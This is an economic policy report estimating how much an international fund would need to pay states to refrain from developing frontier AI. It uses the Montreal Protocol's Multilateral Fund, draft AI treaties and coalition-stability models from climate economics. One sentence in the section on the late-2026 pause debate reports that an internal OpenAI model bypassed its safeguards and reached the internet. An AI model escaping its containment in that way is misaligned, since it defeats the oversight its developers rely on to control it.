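# How much it would cost to pay states not to develop frontier AI

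## What would be bought, and from whom

Some international treaties pay countries to give up harmful products. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' compliance costs. Some researchers and company heads now want limits on the most capable artificial intelligence, and a similar fund could in principle pay states to accept them. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much it would have to pay in total.

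The Multilateral Fund, which supports ozone protection, has approved about $4.5 billion in 35 years. *Tomorrow's market today* (2026), published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, includes forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, most of it on AI infrastructure. At that rate, the four companies would spend the fund's 35-year total in about two and a half days. Neither figure is the price of holding back, because a state that did so would lose the income and power it expects from AI, and capital spending measures only what investors put in.

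In this report, *frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work to build something more capable. *Restraint* is a verified commitment not to develop AI beyond a stated limit, for a fixed time or indefinitely. A *side payment* is money, or something worth money, that one party gives another to accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse.

How large a side payment has to be depends on what the recipient loses. Suppose a water company wants a farmer upstream to stop using a certain pesticide. If a harmless one costs $30 more per hectare, then $30 per hectare is enough compensation, because the farmer still grows and sells the same wheat. That $30 is an *incremental cost*, the extra cost of doing the same thing in a permitted way. But suppose the company wants the field left bare. The farmer then loses the whole profit on the harvest, say $400 per hectare,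 every year. That loss is *forgone value*, the value the seller would otherwise have had. The ozone fund pays incremental costs, since a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold. A state that stops developing frontier AI has no harmless substitute for the systems it does not build, so it loses forgone value, as the farmer with the bare field does. How much it loses depends on exactly what it has promised not to do.

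### What a state could promise

The most concrete proposed limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group best known for warning that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provision is a cap on training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's parameters. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a state would have to show its training code and data to an international technical body. The draft article also requires written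 approval from American and Chinese inspectors, although its commentary describes reporting without approval. Anyone could train freely below 10^22.

Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing capacity, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. They would need about a hundred weeks to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap. A signatory's new general-purpose models would therefore have to use less training compute than some models already in use. The signatory would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, open to inspectors, within 120 days.

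The price depends as much on what the draft treaty permits as on what it bans. States could keep running the models they already have, and the technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above the cap. A state would therefore forgo only the extra value that newer models would bring over those available when it signs, and many of the chips that companies are now buying could go on earning money. On this reckoning, a state that signs later gives up less, because it keeps better models. However, Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a system able to cause catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control use as well as training. A treaty signed that late would take away income that people already have, which would be a different and probably much more expensive thing to ask for.

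A compute cap alone does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under any cap (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, a run at the cap five years after signing would match a run on signing day that used 3^5, or 243, times as much compute, about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. (The estimate comes from years in which compute was growing fast, and it may not hold under a cap.) To limit these gains, the MIRI draft also restricts research and confines mid-sized training runs to a list of approved techniques. A buyer thus has to choose whether to pay for a research ban as well as a cap. The cap alone requires less of the seller but becomes less effective each year. Adding the ban should make the limits hold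 for longer, but the seller then also gives up a field of science and lets foreign inspectors interview the people who worked in it.

Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, with an optional two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on them. Such a pause would mostly postpone income rather than cancel it, and the loss may be smaller than five years' worth, since developers who expect the pause to end can spend it preparing. Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the notice period is meant to give a signatory time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. A buyer should therefore pay by the year, because a lump sum for five years of restraint would secure only four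 months of it with any certainty.

An indefinite halt looks like a much bigger purchase. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits in force for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. They suggest lifting them only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and an expert consensus on the methods. Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to any permanent change in the thresholds, so any other state would be selling restraint without a say in when it ends, and ought to charge for that. It is also unclear whether sellers could deliver an indefinite halt. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that nearly all allow withdrawal, usually with three months' to two years' notice. The United States left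 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. If drafters omit the withdrawal clause, international law normally gives a party no right to leave, but Finke expects states to be warier of signing. If they include it, the halt lasts only as long as each seller prefers it to leaving.

Most states have no frontier programme to stop. They could instead sell a promise never to start one, much as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The option they would give up is probably worth little to a poor country with few chips and engineers. Scher and colleagues expect such states to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions and visa bans in reserve, and would deny AI chips to those that stay out. The case for paying states that were never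 going to build frontier AI is that a programme banned elsewhere can move to them.

### Who has restraint to sell

Few states could build frontier AI soon. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race* counts 64 leading language models, of which 63 are American or Chinese and one, from the company Mistral, is French. Computing capacity is similarly concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, includes an estimate of where AI chips have ended up, based on customs records. The best figure for the EU comes from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, as cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations.

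| Measure | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | – |
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | – |
| Computing capacity, 2026 (Bruegel) | about 78% | – | about 5% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI for the US, Epoch AI for China) | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | – |

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the compute, China a tenth, the EU a twentieth, and everyone else about a tenth. China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound, and the ownership figure of just over 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's compute. Including them would raise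 the 5% to 7% or 8%. This uncertainty complicates paying by the chip, because the seller has reason to hide chips it bought illegally and, once a price is on offer, to claim more than it has.

A country's share of the bill would not simply match its share of compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, MIRI estimates that the next country would catch up in a couple of years. China's tenth of the compute is therefore worth far more to a buyer than a tenth of the total bill, since without China, a pause by America, which has three-quarters of the compute, would gain only about half a year.

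Some states matter to frontier AI almost entirely as suppliers rather than as developers of models. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, Japan supplied 30% of China's imports of chip-making equipment in 2024, and the Netherlands supplied 21%. A fund might want to pay these states not to sell to anyone outside the agreement. They would then lose export earnings, which are much easier to estimate than the value of an AI system that does not exist yet.

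Companies own most of what a treaty between governments would restrict. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Even the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States sponsor seem to belong mostly to companies, according to Epoch AI. The companies that own chips are not always the ones that develop models, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A government can sell a legal ban on certain training runs within its borders. The loss would fall first on shareholders, employees and cloud providers, while the payment would go to the treasury. The government might have to pass some of it on. Scher and colleagues note that if the United States used eminent domain to centralise privately owned chips, the constitution would require it to compensate the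 owners.

A government's laws reach land and buildings more easily than money and people. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, asks whether the United States and China would need capital controls to keep investors from funding laboratories elsewhere if only those two countries stopped. He also asks whether they would have to revoke the passports of researchers who wanted to leave. Ball observes that autocracies commonly do such things, and wonders whether the agreement would have to cover every country able to host large data centres. If it would, paying other states never to start a programme looks worthwhile, because the alternative is to stop money and researchers from leaving. A fund would then need to buy that promise from perhaps dozens of states.

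### The pause debate in late 2026

So far, companies have paused development themselves, for weeks at a time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On November 30 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, postponed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He wants Congress to let the US government halt development temporarily, and to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. Hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Legislation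 has become more likely since the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, had warned in September that the industry's competing incentives could still prevent a slowdown. These proposals fall far short of a five-year pause, let alone one lasting decades, and they rely on American law or a company's own decision. Amodei's approach to other states is to deny them advanced American technology, such as AI chips, and he backs three bills to tighten export restrictions on it.

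## How to calculate the minimum payment

A farmer will leave a field bare if somebody makes up the lost profit. A state considering restraint can reason in the same way, but it also has rival powers to worry about, and frontier AI may endanger its own people. Its *minimum payment* is the smallest payment that leaves it no worse off for accepting restraint:

minimum payment = value if the state refuses − value if it joins

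If the result is negative, the state would accept restraint for nothing, and its minimum payment is zero. Each of the two values has the same three parts:

value = income + strategic value − expected harm

*Strategic value* is the military and political advantage a state expects from frontier AI, apart from income. *Expected harm* is the damage that a disaster would do to the state, multiplied by the probability of the disaster. Subtracting one value from the other gives a more convenient version of the formula:

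minimum payment = income forgone + strategic value forgone − harm avoided

Economists who study environmental treaties use much the same rule. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) calculates what a group of cooperating countries must pay an outsider to cut its pollution. The payment equals the output the outsider loses minus what it gains from the lower pollution. A country that gave up $10 billion of output and gained $2 billion from cleaner air would therefore need $8 billion. The formula has no term for strategic advantage, which is reasonable because countries don't expect to gain a military advantage by emitting more carbon dioxide.

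The formula includes only the harm to the state itself. A disaster that started in one country might kill people in every other country, but a self-interested government would not accept a lower payment to protect them. The danger to other countries affects how much those countries would pay.

### What happens after a refusal

The value to a state of refusing the deal depends on what everyone else does next. The assumption about what they will do is called the *baseline*, and it can change the minimum payment more than any estimate of what AI is worth.

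A *pivotal state* is one whose refusal would make the agreement collapse. The United States and China are probably both pivotal, since neither has much reason to stop developing frontier AI while the other continues. A pivotal state that refuses ends up in a race. Any other state can refuse and continue its own work while the agreement still restrains its rivals, which it may well prefer to joining.

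Suppose a state's prospects are as follows, in billions of dollars a year, compared with a world in which nobody builds new frontier AI. The numbers are made up.

| | Joins | Refuses, and everyone races | Refuses, and the others hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Strategic value | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| Value | −20 | 100 | 370 |
| Minimum payment | – | 120 | 390 |

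If its rivals also develop frontier AI, the state gains no strategic advantage because they advance as fast as it does. (The value of strategic advantage would be positive for a state that expected to win the race and negative for one that expected to lose.) If its rivals hold back, the state gets ahead of them and also faces less danger because there are fewer developers. Its minimum payment then rises from $120 billion to $390 billion a year, although its economy and the treaty are the same in both cases.

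The $80 billion of harm is the most doubtful number in the table. A country that stays out of a climate treaty adds a little to the world's emissions and suffers only a small part of the resulting damage, but a single state building frontier AI might cause a catastrophe on its own. Staying out of an AI agreement should therefore be less attractive than staying out of a climate treaty, provided that the government believes in the danger. If the state expected $200 billion of harm, as in the race, its minimum payment would fall from $390 billion to $270 billion.

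Racing can be a poor alternative to a deal, even for those who would choose to race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who compete for a large prize and may skip safety precautions to go faster. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses all its gains. The developers would all do better if everyone took precautions whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. However, they copy whoever is most successful, and careless developers come to dominate whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the developers end up in a race that is bad for all of them at any disaster risk between 33% and 78%. Adding a strategy that starts safely and then copies the opponent's last move, which often sustains cooperation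 in repeated games, made no difference. A pivotal state that expected such a race should accept a small payment for restraint, or none if everyone else also held back.

### The free-rider problem

A *free rider* enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Eyckmans and Tulkens (2005), in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements*, illustrate free riding with the American decision on whether to ratify a climate treaty. The United States would most like only the European Union to ratify, then both, then neither, and last only itself. It would ratify without payment if its refusal made the European Union leave too, because it prefers both ratifying to neither. If the European Union would stay in regardless, somebody would have to pay the United States to join.

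*International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) gives two tests that correspond to these two baselines. A coalition is *profitable* if every member does at least as well as it would with no agreement. It is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed, and no outsider would gain by joining. Many coalitions are profitable but not stable. In the simplest models, where all countries are alike and choose their emissions at the same time, a stable coalition has at most two members.

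Payments between members can help if the coalition as a whole produces enough to go round. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, state the condition, which they take from earlier work by Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus:

sum of the members' values inside the coalition ≥ sum of what each would get by leaving while the rest stayed

Members can divide the total so that none of them wants to leave if and only if the condition holds.

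Economists disagree about whether a large coalition can meet this condition, mostly because they assume different baselines for what a country would get if it refused to join. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement*, Chander and Tulkens (2005) ask whether a climate coalition can include every country or only small groups. Their payment rule gives each country what it would have had without any cooperation, plus a share of the gains. This can keep every country in the agreement if they all expect a refusal to dissolve it. Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the remaining members would carry on, so each country can demand what it would have had as a free rider, and these demands may add up to more than the agreement is worth.

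Both assumptions are plausible for frontier AI, but for different states. If China refused, the United States could believably threaten to resume development, because it would probably want to anyway. The same threat would be hard to believe if Portugal refused. A fund should therefore expect to compensate the two leading powers for what they would gain by racing each other, and most other states for what they would gain by developing AI while others abstain. The second gain is small for states with few chips and engineers.

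Using the wrong baseline can break up an agreement that has enough money to survive. Eyckmans and Tulkens simulated a climate coalition of Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, roughly the group that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Without payments, the former Soviet Union would have done better by leaving. With payments under Chander and Tulkens' rule, it stayed, but the payments cost Japan so much that Japan would have done better by leaving. Eyckmans and Finus proposed giving each member its free-rider value first, then sharing out whatever was left. Under that rule, all three stayed.

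How much the coalition achieved also depended heavily on its members. The Kyoto group closed only 2.9% of the gap in world welfare between no cooperation and full cooperation. A coalition of the United States, the European Union, China and the rest of the world closed 94.5%, and payments could make that coalition stable too. China mattered because it could cut emissions cheaply, but it cared little about the damage and would have lost from a treaty without compensation. The equivalent in AI would be a state with a large AI programme and little fear of AI.

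Payments to outsiders can also discourage countries from joining an agreement. Hoel and Schneider compare a world in which cooperating countries pay outsiders to cut emissions with one in which they commit not to. For any given set of members, payments leave every country at least as well off. But they also make staying out more attractive, because members fund the payments and outsiders receive them. Fewer countries therefore tend to join, and if enough stay out, total emissions are higher than they would be without payments. Hoel and Schneider assume that staying out also harms a country's reputation or trade. They add that a formal payment system might make staying out more respectable, which would discourage joining further.

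Diamantoudi and colleagues are more hopeful that payments can increase membership. In their model, payments draw in many countries that suffer little from the pollution, but at most two of the countries that suffer badly join, because each of the others would rather let somebody else pay. The larger coalition barely reduces emissions.

Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when countries have to enforce an agreement themselves, payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. In his view, the payments in the Montreal Protocol mainly changed which problem the parties had to solve. Rich countries first had to cut their own emissions, and then they had to get one another to pay for cuts in poor countries. Barrett gives much of the credit for participation to the threat of trade sanctions, which the payments helped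 make fair.

One solution is for the payers to commit in advance. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that payments from a coalition's members could expand it, even to every country, but only with some form of commitment. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, examine when a group of environmentally conscious countries that can commit to cooperating can afford to pay the others to join. In both cases, the difficulty is finding countries that will keep paying when they could leave it to others.

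These results are less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate, because few states could build it soon. Barrett points out that two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, but three or more may not. The United States and China might therefore keep an agreement without a fund. Each additional state with a serious programme makes an agreement harder to sustain, which is one reason to pay states never to start such programmes.

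Sanctions lower the minimum payment because they make refusal less attractive. In the example above, suppose export controls on chips cut the outsider's income from AI by $200 billion a year. If nothing else changed, its minimum payment would fall from $390 billion to $190 billion. But Barrett warns that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be in the interest of those who made it, and with stiff penalties it often isn't. Chip companies would lose a customer, and their governments might prefer the revenue to enforcing the controls.

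### What a delay costs

The income part of the formula depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. If frontier AI would raise income by 1% in an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one, the gain would be worth $300 billion a year. This is a *level effect*, a one-time rise that leaves the later growth rate unchanged.

To add up losses in different years, economists convert them to a *present value*, the sum today that would be worth as much as the later amounts. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $103 next year counts as $100 now. The present value of losing $300 billion at the end of every year for T years is:

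$300 billion × (1 − 1.03^−T) / 0.03

A five-year delay costs about $1.4 trillion. If the halt is permanent, the term 1.03^−T falls to zero, and the cost is $300 billion / 0.03, or $10 trillion. The next table gives the cost in trillions of dollars for other periods and discount rates.

| Length of restraint | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
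| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Permanent | 30 | 10 | 6 |

A buyer and a seller who disagreed about the discount rate might be only a couple of hundred billion dollars apart on the price of a five-year pause, but $24 trillion apart on the price of a permanent halt. Economic growth also changes the price of a permanent halt much more than the price of a five-year pause. The table's figures are for an economy that wouldn't grow without AI. If it grew by 2% a year anyway, the 1% gain from AI would grow with it, and at a 3% discount rate the cost of a permanent halt would triple to $30 trillion. The five-year pause would still cost about $1.4 trillion.

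This calculation assumes that the gain would have arrived immediately without the restraint, and that it arrives in full as soon as the restraint ends. In practice, companies take years to adopt a new technology, so the early years of a delay would cost less than the later ones.

The calculation is very different if AI has a *growth effect*, a lasting rise in the rate at which income grows. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without frontier AI and 3% with it. After a five-year delay, the economy also grows by 3% a year, but from a lower starting point, so its income in every later year is (1.02/1.03)^5, or about 95%, of what it would have been without the delay.

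If AI raises income growth by one percentage point, the present value of the loss from a five-year delay has no finite limit at a discount rate of 3%. The lost income grows with the economy at 3% a year, which cancels the discounting, so every year after the pause adds about $1.4 trillion to the total. After 50 years the total would be about $69 trillion. If AI only raises the level of income by 1%, the same delay costs $1.4 trillion altogether.

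No government would take an infinite price seriously, but there are two obvious ways to get a finite one. The first is to use a higher discount rate. At 5%, the same delay costs about $71 trillion, which is still too large to be much help to a fund. The second is to assume that the faster growth eventually ends. If it lasted 20 years, it would leave income about 22% higher than otherwise. A state that started five years late would catch up in year 25, and at a 3% discount rate it would lose about $29 trillion. This correction seems more sensible, since no economy has accelerated for ever, but it still makes the pause about 20 times as expensive as the 1% level effect does.

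The loss would be smaller if developers spent the pause preparing for its end, or if the state could afterwards adopt systems that other countries had already tested. In either case, the pause would delay part of the growth effect rather than eliminating it.

### What the payers would give

A *payers' ceiling* is the most that those who gain from a state's restraint would give for it. Each payer's own ceiling is its value if the seller accepts restraint, minus its value if the seller refuses. A deal is possible if:

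sum of the payers' ceilings ≥ sum of the sellers' minimum payments

Suppose two countries would pay up to $150 billion and $100 billion a year for the state in the first example not to develop frontier AI. Their combined $250 billion would cover its minimum payment of $120 billion if its refusal would start a race, but not the $390 billion it would require if the others would hold back even without it.

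This is equivalent to the condition for a stable coalition if the payers are also members and would free-ride if they left. The coalition can survive if the members that do better inside than outside gain enough from staying to compensate those that do worse. Non-members can also pay. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus consider money from both inside and outside a coalition in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*. A rich country with no frontier programme might contribute simply because it would suffer in a disaster.

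The leading powers would be both buyers and sellers of restraint. Suppose the United States and China would each lose $100 billion a year by stopping, and each gain $150 billion from the other's restraint. Neither would need a payment, because each would come out $50 billion ahead. If China gained only $60 billion from American restraint, it would be $40 billion short, and the United States could cover that from its own $50 billion surplus. A fund is useful where the gains are uneven like this, and it only has to cover the shortfall.

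The minimum payment is the least a state would accept, and a state with bargaining power will try to get more. A pivotal state has a lot of bargaining power because the payers get nothing without its consent. Its minimum may be low, since a race would be bad for it too, but it can hold out for almost as much as the payers are willing to give. A less important state may have a higher minimum but less bargaining power, because the payers can go ahead without it.

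The payers may also fail to raise the money even if they are willing to pay enough between them. When somebody pays to prevent a disaster, every country that fears it benefits, even countries that contribute nothing. Two countries willing to pay up to $150 billion and $100 billion might each offer $20 billion and hope the other covers the rest.

### A price only the seller knows

Only the seller knows what it expects from its own programme, and it has good reason to exaggerate. The calculation so far has assumed instead that everyone knows what the seller would lose through restraint. Strategic value is particularly easy to inflate, because a government can demand payment for giving up military plans that it refuses to explain.

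Suppose the payers are willing to pay up to $350 billion a year, and they think the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $100 billion or $300 billion. If they offer $300 billion, the seller accepts in either case, and they gain $50 billion. If they offer $100 billion, the seller has a 50% chance of accepting, and they gain $250 billion if it does, for an average gain of $125 billion. So the low offer is better for them. But if the seller's minimum is $300 billion, it refuses, and both sides lose a deal that would have benefited them. The payers would make the high offer only if they were more than 80% sure that the seller's minimum was $300 billion. A seller with a minimum of $100 billion therefore has an incentive to convince them that its minimum is $300 billion.

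Inspectors could check some of the claims by counting chips, looking at budgets and finding out how many engineers a programme employs. Payers could also offer a choice of contracts, such as a modest annual payment for a long halt or a higher one for a short pause. A state that expects little from AI should be readier to accept the long halt, so payers could learn something about its minimum payment from its choice. Neither method would identify a government that sincerely overestimates its prospects, and its minimum payment depends on what it believes.

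A fund could also encourage states to start programmes so that they can be paid to stop. A state that never intended to build frontier AI has a minimum payment of about zero, and it could ask for much more if it first bought land for a data centre and hired some engineers. Paying only for programmes that existed before an early cut-off date would reduce this incentive, but the fund would then have nothing to offer a state that began a serious programme after that date.

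### Why the payments have to continue

A right to leave the agreement at a few months' notice is one reason to pay annually. Even without that right, a seller paid $1.4 trillion upfront for five years of restraint would have no reason to keep its promise unless it faced sanctions or feared the technology. It would already have the money, and resuming development would still be worth $300 billion a year. The payers need something left to withhold for as long as they want the restraint to last.

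With a level effect of 1%, the seller could receive $300 billion a year, and the payments could end with the pause. With a growth effect, the income lost each year would rise from $300 billion in the first year to about $1.7 trillion in the fifth, so a flat payment that looked generous at the start would soon be too small. When the pause ended, the seller would still be 5% poorer than without it. The seller would want compensation for the years after the pause too, but the payers would no longer be receiving anything in return. They would have to include that compensation in the payments made during the pause, while they could still withhold the money.

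The right payment will also change as rivals advance and opinions about the danger shift, so the parties will want to renegotiate it. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that the payment rule earlier economists had recommended for climate agreements was no longer the best one when the agreements could be renegotiated. With regular payments, a new government or a hostile parliament in one of the paying countries could also stop its contributions, and if the others did not make up the difference, the seller would be better off resuming work.

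## What the Multilateral Fund paid for, and why it cost so little

The Multilateral Fund has kept up its payments for 35 years, through many changes of government in the countries that finance it. By 2025 those countries had pledged $5.14 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund had approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion. Its approvals averaged about $128 million a year for the whole developing world. They covered more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, at an average of roughly $425,000 per project.

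The parties to the Montreal Protocol set the fund's budget every three years, in a decision called a *replenishment*. The table gives the budgets in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the parties on technology and costs. The figure in the first row comes from the Multilateral Fund itself, and the one in the last row from allAfrica, a news service.

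| Years | New contributions | Carried over | Interest | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 160 | – | – | 160 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | – | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | – | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | – | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 76 | 23 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 60 | 10 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 74 | 16 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 35 | 15 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 64 | 6 | 508 |
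| 2018–2020 | 500 | 34 | 6 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | – | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 429 | 11 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | – | 695 |

The twelve budgets up to 2026 add up to $6.22 billion, over $1 billion more than the pledges. Most of the difference is double counting, because $1 billion left over from earlier three-year periods appears again in later budgets. Another $87 million is interest. Without these amounts, the budgets come to $5.13 billion, close to the amount pledged.

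The Panel puts the first budget at $240 million instead of $160 million, probably because the parties agreed in 1990 to provide $160 million, plus up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined, chiefly China and India. Both governments had made their membership conditional on financial help. The extra $80 million may be the closest the fund came to setting an opening price for pivotal states, although both countries received much more later.

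### The 2026 decision in Kigali

The fund now pays to remove two families of chemicals from use. HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses but still do some damage to the ozone layer. HFCs, which replaced HCFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so the parties added them to the treaty at a 2016 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali again and agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, as allAfrica and EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) report. Only $360 million of that is new money, the smallest new contribution since the fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation.

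The agreed budget is also much less than the experts had recommended. In May the Panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. A slightly lower range, $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, circulated at the Kigali meeting. allAfrica attributes it to the Panel, while KT Press, a Rwandan news site, attributes it to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The Panel is the more likely source, because delegates had asked it in July for a supplementary report with revised assumptions. The agreed budget would cover 41% to 57% of the need estimated in this lower range.

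The countries that pay thought the estimates were too high. At the July meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the Panel to start from what countries actually consume instead of the official baselines it had used, which can be higher. Australia and the United States added that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon replied that the next budget should match the Panel's figures. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* lists what the delegates eventually requested, including estimates based on what past projects had cost.

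The United States had been making this complaint for some time. In 2025 its delegates predicted that the fund would approve little more than half of its $965 million budget for 2024–2026, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. About a third of the budget was left to carry over. That supports the American view, though the money could have gone unspent because projects were slow rather than because costs were low. The Environmental Investigation Agency wanted another budget of about $965 million, according to KT Press.

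The parties settled on less than half of the highest estimate, even though engineers can check the cost of this work factory by factory. The parties to an AI agreement would have no factories to inspect, so they would probably disagree more widely about the cost.

### Who gets paid, and for what

The fund is cheap partly because it pays only developing countries. A country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals found in fire extinguishers) per person each year. Richer countries had to pay for their own conversion and also finance the fund. They contribute roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and no country gives more than 22% of the total. The largest contributor's share of the new $360 million is therefore at most $79 million, or $26 million a year.

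Developing countries also had more time. They could increase their use of CFCs until 1999 and did not have to stop until 2010. By then companies in richer countries had developed the replacements and learned to make them more cheaply.

The fund pays these countries the incremental cost of switching. The Panel lists the expenses that qualify, such as new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and machines retired early. A refrigerator maker can claim for a new production line, but it has no lost sales to claim for because it goes on selling refrigerators.

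The fund's guidelines turn this into a price per kilogram. Suppose a factory uses 100 tonnes of a chemical each year and the guidelines allow up to $10, a made-up figure, for every kilogram it eliminates. The factory can get at most $1 million. If foreigners own 15% of the company, the fund deducts their share and pays $850,000. The United Nations agency that runs the project gets roughly another 9.6%, or about $82,000, for its own costs. Both percentages are averages the Panel assumes. The Panel estimates the whole budget similarly, multiplying the cuts each country has to make by a cost per kilogram.

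If producers can meet a limit without changing anything, the fund has nothing to pay for. China and India already produce much less HFC than their first limits allow. The Panel therefore expects the fund to pay in 2027–2029 only for drawing up their plans to limit production, not for converting or closing plants.

The closest the fund has come to paying someone to produce nothing is paying for chemical plants to close. In 2013 it agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs by 2030, and the Panel sets aside $23.5 million for this in 2027–2029. But even here, the Chinese chemical industry could sell HFCs instead, to most of the same customers.

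The fund also pays for each conversion only once. A company that has replaced its machines and retrained its staff has little reason to go back, whereas a state that has paused AI development could gain in any year by resuming it. The fund still has money to withhold because countries receive their grants in instalments. For HCFCs used in servicing refrigerators and air conditioners, the last 10% comes in the final year of the plan. Conversion doesn't always last, however. In 2018 the parties had to respond to unexpected emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have phased out by 2010.

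Since 1991 the fund has helped to eliminate about 510,000 tonnes of consumption and production of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to the ozone layer. It has approved less than $9 in funding for each kilogram. The climate benefits alone were worth far more. The fund estimates that the countries it pays avoided emissions equivalent to 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2021. It puts the cost at seven cents a tonne and the benefit to society at $40 a tonne, or $2 trillion in all. This estimate is generous to the fund, because it counts every tonne those countries avoided, whatever the reason. But even if the fund were responsible for only a tenth of them, the benefit would be more than 50 times the cost.

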